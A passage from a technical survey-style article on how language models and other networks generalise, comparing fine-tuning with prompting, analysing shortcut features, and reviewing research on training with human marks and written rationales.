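| 100 comparisons of nonsense objects, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | Reverse the comparison | Prompt somewhat better |
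| 69 pairs of statements, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon" | Draw the conclusion, here that all troff are yomp | Prompt much better, fine-tuning above chance |
| 2,200 short documents about 110 invented categories | Reverse facts, combine them, or infer the properties of a category from its parent alone | Prompt better for reversing and combining, little different for the last test |

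The fine-tuned model scored close to zero on the celebrities, though guessing among the four names would have given about 25%. It did worse than chance because it always chose names it had learned to write as outputs, whatever the description. Its score therefore reflects this tendency as well as a failure to reverse the facts.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) repeated the celebrity experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*. They reduced this problem by also training the model to write names from the whole set at random. The fine-tuned model still failed to name people from their descriptions, even with 16 attempts per question, so that problem can't have been the whole cause. The model with the facts in its prompt did best.

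Fine-tuning did better when other facts supported the answer. In the documents about invented categories, the fine-tuned model reversed some facts correctly, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that it used associations to do so. For instance, a model that has learned that eagles have wings may connect eagles with birds without reversing "birds include eagles".

The advantage of the prompt also depended on the model. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, a smaller version, did worse on some tests, including the test of combining facts, with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning. The larger model's score with the prompt also fell considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with invented words.

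### Adding inferences to the training data

Lampinen and colleagues then used what a model can infer from a prompt to improve the fine-tuning data. They asked a language model to rephrase and reverse individual sentences, and to work out the consequences of one document with the whole dataset in its prompt, then added the results to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set raised the celebrity score to about the level reached by prompting. On the invented categories, fine-tuning on the larger set often did better than prompting.

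Although the added sentences followed from the original facts, an added reversal may be the exact answer to a test question. Chaudhry and colleagues checked this with two sets of invented categories, adding inferences for only one. On the other set, the model did no better than after ordinary fine-tuning. It had learned the added answers but not a general ability to reverse or combine facts.

The model was also trained to reason before answering, first on a few worked examples written by another model and then by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The ability to reason did carry over to the second set of categories. The model was good at combining facts, because it could recall one fact, write it down and then recall the next. It still did much worse than the prompted model on strict reversals, where no chain of other facts leads to the answer.

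The model tried to answer these reversed questions by guessing and checking. When asked who had swum with the mythical Kraken, for example, it went through the celebrities it could recall and retrieved each one's description. This replaces a backward question with a series of forward ones. It fails if the right name never comes up or the model recalls a description incorrectly.

In an exploratory experiment, Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on eight examples of an invented mathematical procedure. The model performed better when a one-sentence rationale before each training answer named the kinds of function involved, such as an exponential multiplied by a trigonometric function. Placing the rationale after the answer did not help, nor did unrelated statements about mathematics. As with prompts, much of the benefit may have come from the model writing the rationale before it answered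 a new problem.

### A comparison that favours fine-tuning

Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* that many earlier comparisons were unfair to one side, for instance because the models differed in size or were fine-tuned for a single pass through the data. They gave 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, the same strings from artificial languages, either in a prompt or as training data. A grammar determined which strings were correct, and the researchers made incorrect ones by changing a single symbol. They then measured how well a model's probabilities separated correct strings from incorrect ones, with a score of 0.5 being no better than guessing and 1 being perfect.

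After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model families scored from 0.59 (Llama 3) to 0.78 (Qwen). Fine-tuning was also generally better when both methods used the same number of examples, though three models of about 7 billion parameters did nearly as well with a prompt. When the researchers changed rules of the grammar between learning and testing, the two methods did about equally well, and both handled only small changes.

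These results are compatible with the ones on invented facts. A new string from the same grammar is another case of a pattern the model has seen many times, whereas reversing a fact means using one particular piece of information in a new way. Fine-tuning can be better than prompting for new strings and worse for reversed facts. Ghosh and colleagues also used fairly small models with no instruction training, and such models may be weak at learning from a prompt.

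To compare inductive biases, they measured whether the same strings were difficult for both methods. The correlation was positive but below 0.8, and it tended to fall as the number of examples rose, perhaps because both methods still depended heavily on pretraining when they had few examples. The measure is rough, since two learners can find the same strings difficult for different reasons.

### Why training favours easy features

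Fine-tuning and pretraining both change weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. This process tends to favour features that are easy to extract from the input. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) found that when two features each predicted the label perfectly, image networks relied on colour over shape and shape over texture. The same ranking held before training, when a simple classifier could read colour from the network most accurately, then shape, then texture.

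A network can also rely on an easy feature when a harder one predicts the label better. In another experiment, the inputs were 32 binary digits. A network could extract the easy feature from the first 16 with a weighted sum. The hard feature, in the other 16, was an exclusive or (XOR), which depends on how digits combine and can't be predicted from any single digit. The hard feature matched the label in 90% of the 256 training examples. The network learned to use it when the easy feature was uninformative, but relied more on the easy feature when that one matched the label in 80% of cases.

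Lovering and colleagues (2021) tested a related idea on pretrained language models, in which earlier training has made some features easier to extract than others.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a trained model can rely entirely on an easy feature. Each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1. The correct label is y = −x₁x₂, which is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. The third number, x₃, is a shortcut that equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are noise.

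| x₁ | x₂ | y | y × x₁ | y × x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The last two columns both average zero, so neither x₁ nor x₂ says anything about the label by itself. For the shortcut, the average of y × x₃ is 1 − 2λ, or 0.8 if λ is 0.1. Informally, the proof then goes as follows:

1. The network starts with very small weights, so its outputs are near zero and every example affects the weights about equally. The average example increases reliance on x₃ immediately. A neuron gets a consistent push to use x₁ only if it already uses x₂, and the reverse, so XOR starts with almost nothing to build on.
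2. Each neuron also has an outgoing weight that sets its effect on the answer. After a very short time, this weight and the neuron's weight on x₃ have the same sign. Each then makes the other grow, and reliance on the shortcut increases exponentially.
3. Once the network is confident about the examples that fit the shortcut, they have little further effect on its weights. Only the exceptions still produce large errors, and there are too few of them to teach the network XOR in the time available.

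The theorem covers a network with two layers of weights and ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs. Both layers learn at once from fresh, correctly labelled examples at every step. The starting weights θ and the step size η must be small, and the number of neurons must lie between limits that depend on d. Each step must use a batch much larger than d × log⁶(d) ÷ θ². The strongest condition requires λ to be much smaller than 1 ÷ log(d), so exceptions become vanishingly rare as inputs get longer.

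Under these conditions, with very high probability, after roughly log(d) ÷ η steps:

accuracy where the shortcut works ≥ 1 − d^(−C)

accuracy where the shortcut fails ≤ d^(−C)

Here C is a large constant. The network is nearly always right on the first group and nearly always wrong on the second, although it has seen about enough data to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

The condition on λ limits what the theorem can explain. LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that if the share of exceptions stays constant, the network eventually learns XOR but also keeps the shortcut, with separate groups of neurons for each. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI examples that supported or contradicted the overlap shortcut, and about one in nine contradicted it. That is closer to the constant case, and BERT was pretrained, so the theorem doesn't account for BERT's errors on HANS.

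A shortcut can win even when it is no simpler than the intended feature. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analyse linear networks, which can only add up weighted inputs, on data that form clusters. Suppose that cluster k contains a share π of the data, that its centre is at distance m from the origin, and that the centres lie in perpendicular directions. If s is the average variance within clusters, then:

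learning speed = s + πm²

size of the final weight = πm ÷ (s + πm²)

The error along each direction shrinks as e^(−η × speed × t), where t is the training time. Take two clusters with m = 1, one with 95% of the data and the other with 5%:

| Variance within clusters | Speed, large cluster | Speed, small cluster | Final weight, large | Final weight, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
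| 0.5 | 1.45 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.09 |

With no variance, the network learns the rarer feature 19 times more slowly but eventually gives it the same weight. With variance, the rarer feature still has about a seventh of the weight when training has finished, and training for longer would not help. Lim and colleagues found similar patterns in more complex networks, including an image classifier that could use the background of a photograph to identify a bird. Their theory also shows that the preference can persist when the training method limits how confidently the network separates the labels, so one common explanation cannot be the only cause.

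A feature can be easy to learn because it has a simple form or because many examples contain it. Rationales in the training data can sometimes overcome a preference for easy features, but adding ambiguous examples would only strengthen that preference.

### Where the information is and what came before

These theorems are about training, so they don't apply directly to learning from a prompt. But a prompted model already has preferences from pretraining, which used gradient descent. The base GPT-3 model's preference for the length and capitals of online comments could have come from that training, though nobody has traced its source.

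Whether a model can reverse a fact depends on whether the fact is in its context or only in its weights. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, trained small transformers from scratch on 20,000 invented facts and their reversals, holding out 200 reversals for the test. The networks could state the original facts and could reverse a fact given in the context, but they almost always failed to reverse one stored only in their weights. The researchers propose that training stores a fact in a form suited to the question it answered at the time, so learning to answer "Who did Plato teach?" may not help with "Who taught Aristotle?".

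They then gave other networks a retrieval system that always placed the relevant training document in the context, along with some irrelevant ones. These networks reversed the held-out facts very well. Retrieving only irrelevant documents did not substantially help, so the benefit came from having the fact itself in the context.

Retrieval worked well only with the right training data. In 12.5% of the original training sequences, a fact and its reversal appeared together, so a network could learn to reverse a fact in its input. When the researchers removed these sequences, networks with retrieval got only about 12% of the held-out reversals right. The figure was about 6% on a similar task that required using codebook entries that were defined but never used in training.

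*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar role for training data when the facts are stored in the model's weights. A small transformer learned attributes of various subjects from text whose grammar signalled which attribute came next. It did poorly when it instead had to infer the kind of attribute from examples in the prompt. After fine-tuning on such examples for some subjects, it could make the inference for the others too, without learning any new facts about them.

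## Training on marked evidence

A developer who wants a network to use the harder of two features can mark the parts of each input that justify its label. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko tried this with film reviews in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (2007). One of them read 1,800 reviews and highlighted the passages that would persuade someone to see or avoid the film, usually about eight per review.

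Their classifier was a support vector machine, which gives each word a weight and labels a review by the sign of the total. For each highlighted passage, they made a copy of the review without it and required the classifier to be less sure about the copy than about the original:

y × (w·x − w·v) ≥ µ × (1 − ξ)

x represents the words in the original and v those in the copy, and w holds the weights, so w·x and w·v are the two totals. The label y is 1 for a positive review and −1 for a negative one. The margin µ sets how far apart the totals must be, and ξ, which can't be negative, allows exceptions with a penalty.

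Since x and v differ only in the words that disappear when the passage is removed, the constraint makes the combined weight of those words favour the correct label. It doesn't directly limit the weights of other words, so "film" can keep a large weight if it appears in every positive review.

With 1,600 training reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, and highlighting only half of the reviews gave 91.7%. A classifier trained on the highlighted passages alone did worse than one trained on whole reviews, so the text outside the highlights was useful too. But the 200 test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the gain isn't evidence that the classifier had stopped using features that would fail elsewhere.

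Some highlights were ambiguous too. In a pilot study, one annotator highlighted "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" as support for a positive label. Another, who had misjudged the review as negative, highlighted part of the same passage as support for a negative label.

### Penalising the wrong evidence

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, used marks in the opposite way, to show what a neural network should ignore. Training minimises this loss:

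L = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ [Aₙⱼ × ∂(Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)/∂xₙⱼ]² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

- n numbers the training examples, k the classes and j the features of the input, such as pixels.
- yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class for example n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability that the model gives to that class.
- xₙⱼ is the value of feature j in example n, and Aₙⱼ is 1 if an annotator marked it as irrelevant and 0 otherwise.
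- ∂(…)/∂xₙⱼ is the input gradient, the rate at which the quantity in brackets changes when xₙⱼ changes slightly.
- θᵢ are the model's weights, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the second and third terms.

The first term is the usual classification loss, the second penalises sensitivity to irrelevant features, and the third discourages large weights.

Suppose each review has a sentiment score x₁ and a topic score x₂. A review praising a film has scores (1, 1) and label 1, and a review complaining about a restaurant has scores (−1, −1) and label 0. A simple model gives label 1 the probability p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂))). If an annotator marks topic as irrelevant, the penalty for each review is [w₂ × (1 − 2p)]². The table compares three models that fit the two reviews equally well.

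| w₁ | w₂ | Classification loss per review | Penalty per review, before λ₁ | Probability of label 1 for restaurant praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.049 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.049 | 1.84 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.049 | 7.37 | 0.05 |

Both models fit the labels equally well, but the marks favour the first, which uses only sentiment. Without marks, the third term of the loss would favour the second model, because 1.5² + 1.5² is half of 3². Marking both features as irrelevant would have a similar effect. Such a penalty acts as general regularisation, which discourages a close fit to the training data without singling out a feature. Ross and colleagues note that it can improve generalisation without annotation.

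The researchers tested the loss on images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in one corner. In training, the shade of the patch identified the digit, but in the test it was random. An ordinary network scored 99.6% in training and 55% in the test. When the researchers marked the patches as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same level as a network trained and tested on digits without patches. They had added the patches themselves, so the marks were exact.

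Accuracy on held-out training images is a poor guide for choosing λ₁, because those images contain the same shortcut and a network that uses it would score higher. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about the same size. For cases where nobody knows what to mark, they propose training one network, marking the features to which it was most sensitive, and training another with those marks. On the digits, doing this once was enough to recover normal accuracy.

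### What a small gradient leaves open

A gradient measures how the model responds to tiny changes at one point, so the penalty can be zero even if the model relies entirely on the marked feature. Suppose the topic score, x₂, adds −3 to the total when it is below −0.1 and 3 when it is above 0.1, with a steep line in between. A network of ReLU neurons can compute this function exactly. Every training review has a topic score of 1 or −1, where the function is flat, so the gradient is zero. Yet changing praise for a film into praise for a restaurant moves the total from 3 to −3, and the model gives the wrong label with 95% confidence.

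Even in the simple model, the penalty disappears for any review with p = 0.5, because the slopes of the two log probabilities cancel. The marks can also be incomplete. If an annotator marks "soup" as irrelevant but overlooks "waiter", a network can still detect the topic from that word. Changing the feature in the test, as Ross and colleagues did with the grey patches, therefore gives better evidence than a small gradient.

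### Marks from people

*ER-Test* (2022) covers two language tasks and six datasets. It reports that training a model to focus on the words people highlighted had little effect on test cases like the training data, but could produce large gains on cases unlike it (out-of-distribution cases).

Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) report figures in *REFER* that look less favourable. Their system has an extractor, which learns to select the words that people highlighted, and a classifier, which learns to rely on the selected words. They trained it on e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset of sentence pairs with human highlights, and tested it with and without the loss terms for rationales.

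| Test set | Accuracy without rationale terms | Accuracy with them |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.5% | 90.3% |
| MNLI | 74.7% | 74.1% |
| HANS | 67.1% | 66.1% |
| MNLI pairs edited to change the label | 82.7% | 82.1% |
| MNLI pairs edited without changing the label | 88.7% | 88.4% |
| 50 MNLI pairs with new highlights | 76.0% | 78.0% |

Accuracy fell slightly on every set except the last, where the gain of two percentage points amounts to one sentence pair. This comparison doesn't support Ghasemi Madani and Minervini's claim of better accuracy on out-of-distribution data. The training did change which words the extractor selected. On e-SNLI, their overlap with human highlights rose from 0.25 to 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier's predictions depended more on the selected words. Whether such selections reveal a model's actual reasons is a separate question.

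The result on HANS is perhaps not surprising, because marks can direct a model to particular words but can't show how those words are related. In the earlier example of a doctor paid by an actor, highlighting "doctor", "paid" and "actor" doesn't show who paid whom, so the highlight fits the overlap shortcut as well as it fits the correct reading.

### Marks that a model learns

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, replaced the human annotator with a second network in a method called ALIGN, which they published at the AAAI conference in 2026. The second network, or masker, gives each pixel of a photograph a value between 0 and 1. If M is this mask, x the image and f the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, the masker's main loss is:

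(f(x × M) − f(x × (1 − M)) − 1)²

The loss is lowest when the classifier gives the correct class a probability of one from the pixels inside the mask and zero from the pixels outside it. Other terms keep the mask small and smooth. The two networks train alternately, and an extra loss penalises the classifier for basing its prediction on pixels outside the mask.

The researchers tested out-of-distribution accuracy by training on one of four photograph collections, which share the same five classes, and testing on the other three. The table shows the average of the three test scores for each training collection. DRE, an earlier method, serves as a control because its results on the researchers' ordinary tests are identical to those they report for ALIGN without the mask loss.

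| Training collection | Ordinary training | DRE | ALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2007 | 76.9% | 75.0% | 76.8% |
| LabelMe | 71.2% | 66.5% | 77.2% |
| Caltech101 | 44.2% | 46.2% | 46.6% |
| SUN09 | 65.9% | 69.3% | 63.0% |

ALIGN had the highest accuracy among the five methods shown for 8 of the 12 pairs of collections, and did worse than ordinary training on the other four. Its average lead over ordinary training was a modest 1.3 points, most of which came from LabelMe. Hong and colleagues tested deliberately poor masks only on photographs from the training collection, not on these pairs. On VOC2007, using each pixel's brightness as the mask gave 86.90%, compared with 86.91% for the learned mask.

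A learned mask also can't supply the information a person can. The masker learns from the same labels as the classifier, so if grass and cows always appeared together, nothing in its loss would identify the cow as the intended evidence. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, describe this problem in beer reviews, where comments on aroma and palate are so closely correlated that either can predict the aroma rating. They proposed selecting words that are both necessary and sufficient for the label, which requires assumptions about cause and effect. In a simulation, this criterion favoured the two true causes over a noisy copy of one of them. The noise made it possible to distinguish the copy from the original using the labels.

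### The random-marks objection

When marks improve out-of-distribution accuracy, the gain may be unrelated to what they mark. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined HINT and SCR, two methods that train a model to answer questions about images by using the regions people consider relevant. A model that guesses from the wording of the question scores poorly on the test set, VQA-CPv2, because the usual answers to each type of question differ between training and test. The researchers trained the same model with correct marks, with marks on irrelevant regions and with random marks.

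| Marks in training | Test accuracy, HINT | Test accuracy, SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Correct | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant regions | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed throughout training | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The kind of mark made no statistically significant difference. All the versions did worse on their own training questions than the model without marks. HINT with correct marks scored 73.9% on these questions, compared with 84.0% for the model without marks. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the extra loss had acted as general regularisation. It disrupted the link between question types and common answers, and any such disruption helps on this test. A model trained with a loss that used no marks and pushed its scores for every answer towards zero reached 48.9%. On a related dataset where the usual answers did not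 change, HINT with correct marks lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

Correct marks made the models somewhat better at finding the relevant regions. But even then, only about 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on one of the three most relevant regions.

### Replies and a better control

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accept much of this criticism. They tested five earlier methods, including HINT and SCR, and found that most did not beat models trained without marks. Their own method makes fuller use of the marks by training the model to answer correctly from the marked regions alone, to be uncertain from the unmarked regions alone, and to match its input gradients to the marks. The table shows out-of-distribution accuracy for one model. The column for no marks gives the better of two baselines, one of which hides random parts of the image during training.

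| Dataset | Source of the marks | No marks | Correct marks | Random marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI | Program that generated the images | 39.1% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| GQA | Question programs and annotated scenes | 31.8% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| VQA-HAT | People | 29.3% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

General regularisation alone can't explain why correct marks helped here while random marks did harm. Training without marks is a fairer baseline than training with random marks, which force the model to answer from regions that may not contain the answer. Compared with no marks, the program's exact marks improved results by 4.7 points and marks from people by 1.9 points.

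Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, object to how visual grounding methods are tested. The models receive features that another network extracted from the image, and these often omit the object the question is about. A correct mark then helps little, because the model has no relevant information to attend to. They report that the methods can be much more effective when the relevant content is present.

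Giving each example the marks of another example would be a stronger control than random marks, because it keeps their number, size and usual position the same. Researchers would tune the penalty strength separately for correct and shuffled marks, and also test a regulariser that uses no marks. If regularisation explains the gain, correct marks, shuffled marks and the regulariser without marks should all perform about equally well. Some researchers scramble free-text rationales for the same purpose.

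Reversing the marks would be even more informative. One model could train on ambiguous reviews with topic marked as irrelevant, and another with sentiment marked as irrelevant. If the models learned from the content of the marks, each would follow the unmarked feature, whereas general regularisation would affect both in the same way. Ross and colleagues ran a similar test on 25-pixel images in which either the corners or the top row revealed the class. Without marks, their network always learned the corner rule, but it learned the top-row rule when they marked the corners as irrelevant. When they marked everything except the corners as irrelevant, it reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without marks. At least in these small images, the content of the marks determined which rule the network learned.

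## Training a model to produce rationales

Unlike marks, which show where the evidence is, a written rationale can name the feature that decides the label. A developer can train a model to output this rationale with the label, so the training target for the complaint about cold soup becomes "0, because this is about a restaurant" instead of 0 alone. The model could still choose the label without using the topic. But it must learn to detect topics to write about them, and it may then use that ability to choose the label as well.

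In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*, Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on examples that several features explained equally well. They used rewards to train agents in simulated rooms, and the agents started with no knowledge of language.

### Finding the odd one out

Each agent moved around a two- or three-dimensional room containing four objects and saw its surroundings as pixels. It earned a reward for choosing the odd one out, such as the only green object among purple ones. The objects' other features varied in pairs, with two pentagons and two triangles, for example. An agent had to compare all four objects, because a triangle could look unique among three of them when the fourth was also a triangle.

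During training, a program wrote short rationales about what the agent was doing. Before a choice, it described the relevant properties of the object the agent was facing. Afterwards, it stated which features made the choice right or wrong. The agent's memory fed several outputs, including one for actions and one for text, and training adjusted the whole network to reduce a combined loss. Without the terms for other purposes, such as reconstructing the image, the loss was:

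L = L_action + 0.033 × L_rationale

L_rationale = −Σ log P(next word of the rationale)

Because both outputs read from the same memory, errors in the text changed what the memory stored for choosing actions.

In the two-dimensional room, agents trained with rationales chose correctly 91.3% of the time, compared with 61.9% for agents trained without them. In the three-dimensional room, the figures were 92.7% and 29.5%, and choosing at random would give 25%. In the two-dimensional room, the agents without rationales had learned to use position and, to some extent, colour, but not shape or texture. When the researchers limited the task to shape and texture, agents without rationales made some progress. The easy features seem to have kept them from learning the harder ones, much as in the image networks that Hermann and Lampinen studied.

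### Three features that fit equally well

In a further experiment, the target in every training episode had a unique colour, shape and texture, so an agent could follow any of the three and earn the same rewards. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape, a third a unique texture, and the fourth had no unique feature. Some agents trained without rationales, and others trained with rationales that only ever mentioned one feature.

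| Rationales in training | Choices in the test |
|---|---|
| None | Colour 55.4%, shape 24.2%, texture 15.4% |
| About colour only | Colour 95.5% |
| About shape only | Shape 87.5% |
| About texture only | Texture 86.2% |

Without rationales, the agents tended to choose by colour, the easiest feature. Rationales about texture raised the share of choices that followed texture from 15.4% to 86.2%, although the relationship between texture and reward was the same in every condition.

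General regularisation can't explain this result, because it would have affected the three groups with rationales in the same way. Each group instead followed the feature named in its own rationales. The design tests whether the content of written rationales matters, just as reversing the marks would test whether the choice of highlighted evidence matters.

The earlier odds calculation doesn't explain the result well either, because it depended on what a rationale reveals about its writer, and an agent with no prior exposure to language can't reason about a writer's intentions. A more likely explanation is that predicting the text changed which features were easy to use. The unique object might be green and striped in one episode and green and solid in the next, so the agent couldn't predict a sentence about texture from colour. It had to extract the texture from the pixels and store it.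 Once texture was in memory, the part of the network that chose actions could easily use it too. Lampinen and colleagues also think the rationales shaped the agent's internal representations, but they did not examine those representations directly in this experiment.

### Why predicting worked better than receiving

Since the rationale was an output, the agents didn't need to be given one in the test. Lampinen and colleagues also gave some agents the rationales as input, but those agents did no better than agents with no rationales. Agents that both received the rationales and had to predict them did worse than agents that only predicted them.

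An agent that receives an explanation as input has a reason to use it only if it helps earn rewards, and an agent that doesn't understand the words may never discover that they help. An agent trained to predict the explanation can't ignore it in the same way, because the loss stays high until the agent's memory holds what the words describe. Combining the two probably did harm because an agent that receives the sentence it is supposed to predict can copy the words without looking at the objects.

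The timing fits this account. The agents became much better at predicting the rationales before they mastered the task, so the relevant features would have been available while they were still learning which object to choose. More training signal was not enough by itself, since agents that reconstructed the whole image instead of predicting rationales still failed to learn the harder features, even though an image gives the network far more to predict than a sentence does. Using half of the episodes to practise finding, say, the red object also helped little.

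Prompted language models behave differently from Lampinen and colleagues' agents. In one of Ye and Durrett's tasks, Text-Davinci-002 benefited from rationales that it only read. It had already learned the language from its training text, which included many cases where a reason bears on an answer. The agents had to learn the language and the task together, from many repetitions of similar sentences. Lampinen and colleagues did not test agents that could read their own predictions at the next step, as a language model does when it writes a rationale before an answer.

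### Learning to experiment

In another task, unlike in the confounded rooms, the agents could find out for themselves which feature mattered. Each episode had four trials, and a single feature (colour, shape or texture) determined the correct choice in all of them. In the first three trials, the agent had a wand that could change one property of one object. In the fourth, the wand no longer worked, and one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. A correct choice earned a reward of 1 in each of the first three trials and 10 in the last, so it was worth using the early trials to learn which feature mattered.

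In the easy version, all the objects started out the same in a given attribute, such as colour. The agent could turn one of them green and choose it, and a reward meant that colour mattered. In the hard version, the values came in pairs, such as two green objects and two purple ones. Turning one green object purple left the other as the only green one, so the agent had to change one object and then choose the other member of its original pair.

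Agents trained with rationales succeeded in 96.9% of easy episodes and 90.5% of hard ones. Without rationales they succeeded in 24.0% and 24.6%, about what random choices would give. The rationales in this task named the feature that earned rewards, as in "incorrect, the dimension is shape". The agents had to predict these sentences rather than being given them, and could do so reliably only by working out the feature from the experiments.

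In the hard version, the agent could not learn without rationales about the outcome of a choice. Descriptions of the objects alone, which don't connect the agent's experiment with its result, produced no learning.

The agents' success depended on rationales that were always true and always about the agent's current situation. Unlike a program, people can't guarantee this. All the tasks were variations on finding the odd one out. The confounded test used three training runs for each condition, and results for the agents without rationales varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 7.6 points for shape. The differences between conditions are much larger than that, so more runs would probably not change the main finding. It is far less certain that the finding holds for other tasks or for rationales that people write.

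### Labels followed by free text

A self-rationalising language model produces both a label and a free-text rationale. If it writes the label first, its setup is like the agents', and training on rationales can improve the labels only by changing the model's weights.

Ross, Peters and Marasović (*Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, 2022) used this order to test whether human rationales make models rely less on spurious features, which predict the label in the training data but not in the cases that matter later. (The first author is not the Ross of the gradient penalty.) They fine-tuned six models with 140 to 774 million parameters, two each from the BART, GPT-2 and T5 families. They used 1,000 to 100,000 sentence pairs from SNLI for natural language inference, and 1,000 to 7,598 multiple-choice questions about common sense. In one SNLI pair, one sentence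 describes a couple playing in the tide with their young son, and the other describes a family sitting down for dinner. The label is "contradiction", and the rationale is that the family cannot be doing both at once.

The researchers tested the models on HANS and on sentence pairs that people had edited to change the label. They also searched the training data for words and other surface features associated with particular labels, and collected ordinary test cases where those associations gave the wrong answer. In SNLI, for example, the word "sleeping" is associated with contradiction, so a pair that contains it but has another label counts as hard.

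Training on rationales helped in some settings and hurt in others. On natural language inference, rationales made BART and GPT-2 models more robust when there were few training examples. With many examples, most models trained on rationales did worse on the hard cases than models trained on labels alone. Both T5 models did worse on HANS with every amount of data. On commonsense questions, the results were less consistent, and most improvements on the hard cases were no larger than their standard errors.

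*Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Correlations* (Ludan, Meng and colleagues, 2023) reaches the more positive conclusion stated in its title. *Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) describes that work as showing better generalisation on challenging inference tasks. The positive conclusion is compatible with the results of Ross and colleagues, who found both gains and losses, depending on several conditions.

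Rationales add most when there are few labels. With 1,000 sentence pairs, a sentence explaining why a family can't be in two places at once gives the model information that the labels alone don't provide. With 100,000 pairs, the model can learn much more from the labels, and learning to write rationales may compete with learning to choose labels. This explanation is a guess, but it would also account for the effect of model size.

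Within each family, the larger model generally gained more from rationales or lost less. With many examples, rationales hurt BART-base but not BART-large. There is no such trend across families, so size is not the only factor. All six models are tiny by current standards, and the trend may not hold for models hundreds of times larger.

**Strength of the spurious features.** Ross and colleagues found 3,496 spurious features in SNLI but only 43 in the commonsense data, and suggest that rationales may have larger effects in datasets with more of these features. They measured each association with a z-statistic, which measures how far it exceeds what chance would produce. Word overlap in SNLI had a z of 140, while the strongest feature in the commonsense data, the word "fountain", had 3.5. Dataset size explains some of this gap. For a feature of a given strength and frequency, z grows with the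 square root of the number of examples. SNLI has 72 times as many examples, which would multiply z by about 8.5, but the actual gap is a factor of 40. The two tasks also differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feature strength. Isolating it would require planting one cue in a single dataset and varying how often it agrees with the label.

The commonsense data came with several kinds of rationale for each question. For the question of where to get a dog, a positive rationale explains why "pet store" is right, and a negative one explains why a park or a neighbour's house is wrong. With 1,000 examples, BART-large scored 49.0% on the hard cases without rationales. Positive rationales raised this score by 2.2 points, while negative ones lowered it by 3.7 and rationales combining both kinds lowered it by 1.7. Negative rationales are about twice as long as positive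 ones, but they still lowered the score when shortened to the maximum length of the positive ones. Ross and colleagues suggest that a negative rationale helps less because most of it is about the wrong answers.

Improvement on one robustness test is also a poor predictor of improvement on others. Across all the models and amounts of data, the effect of rationales on HANS had a correlation of only 0.27 with their effect on the edited sentence pairs. After training on 1,000 rationales, BART-large gained 1.75 points on the edited pairs, but its HANS score only rose from 50.2% to 50.6%. A model that followed word overlap alone would score about the same, so there is no sign that the rationales stopped the model from relying on this shortcut. The rationales contained reasons why each label was right, but nothing about shared words being poor evidence.

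### Rationales before the answer

More recent work often has the model write its rationale before its answer, so that the rationale can also help it answer at test time. In *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared this format with training on answers alone across 18 datasets. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on up to 20,000 examples per dataset, keeping only the GPT-3.5 rationales that had led to the right answer.

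Accuracy rose by more than 40% on all four mathematics datasets and also improved on science questions. But it fell on 11 of the 18 datasets, mostly in tasks such as classifying text or working out what a word refers to. Accuracy still fell on some tasks when the researchers used other models, including one with 13 billion parameters, or had stronger models write the rationales.

The gains were larger on harder tasks. If a is the accuracy of a model trained on answers alone, the fitted relationship is roughly:

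change in accuracy = 0.67 − 0.80 × a

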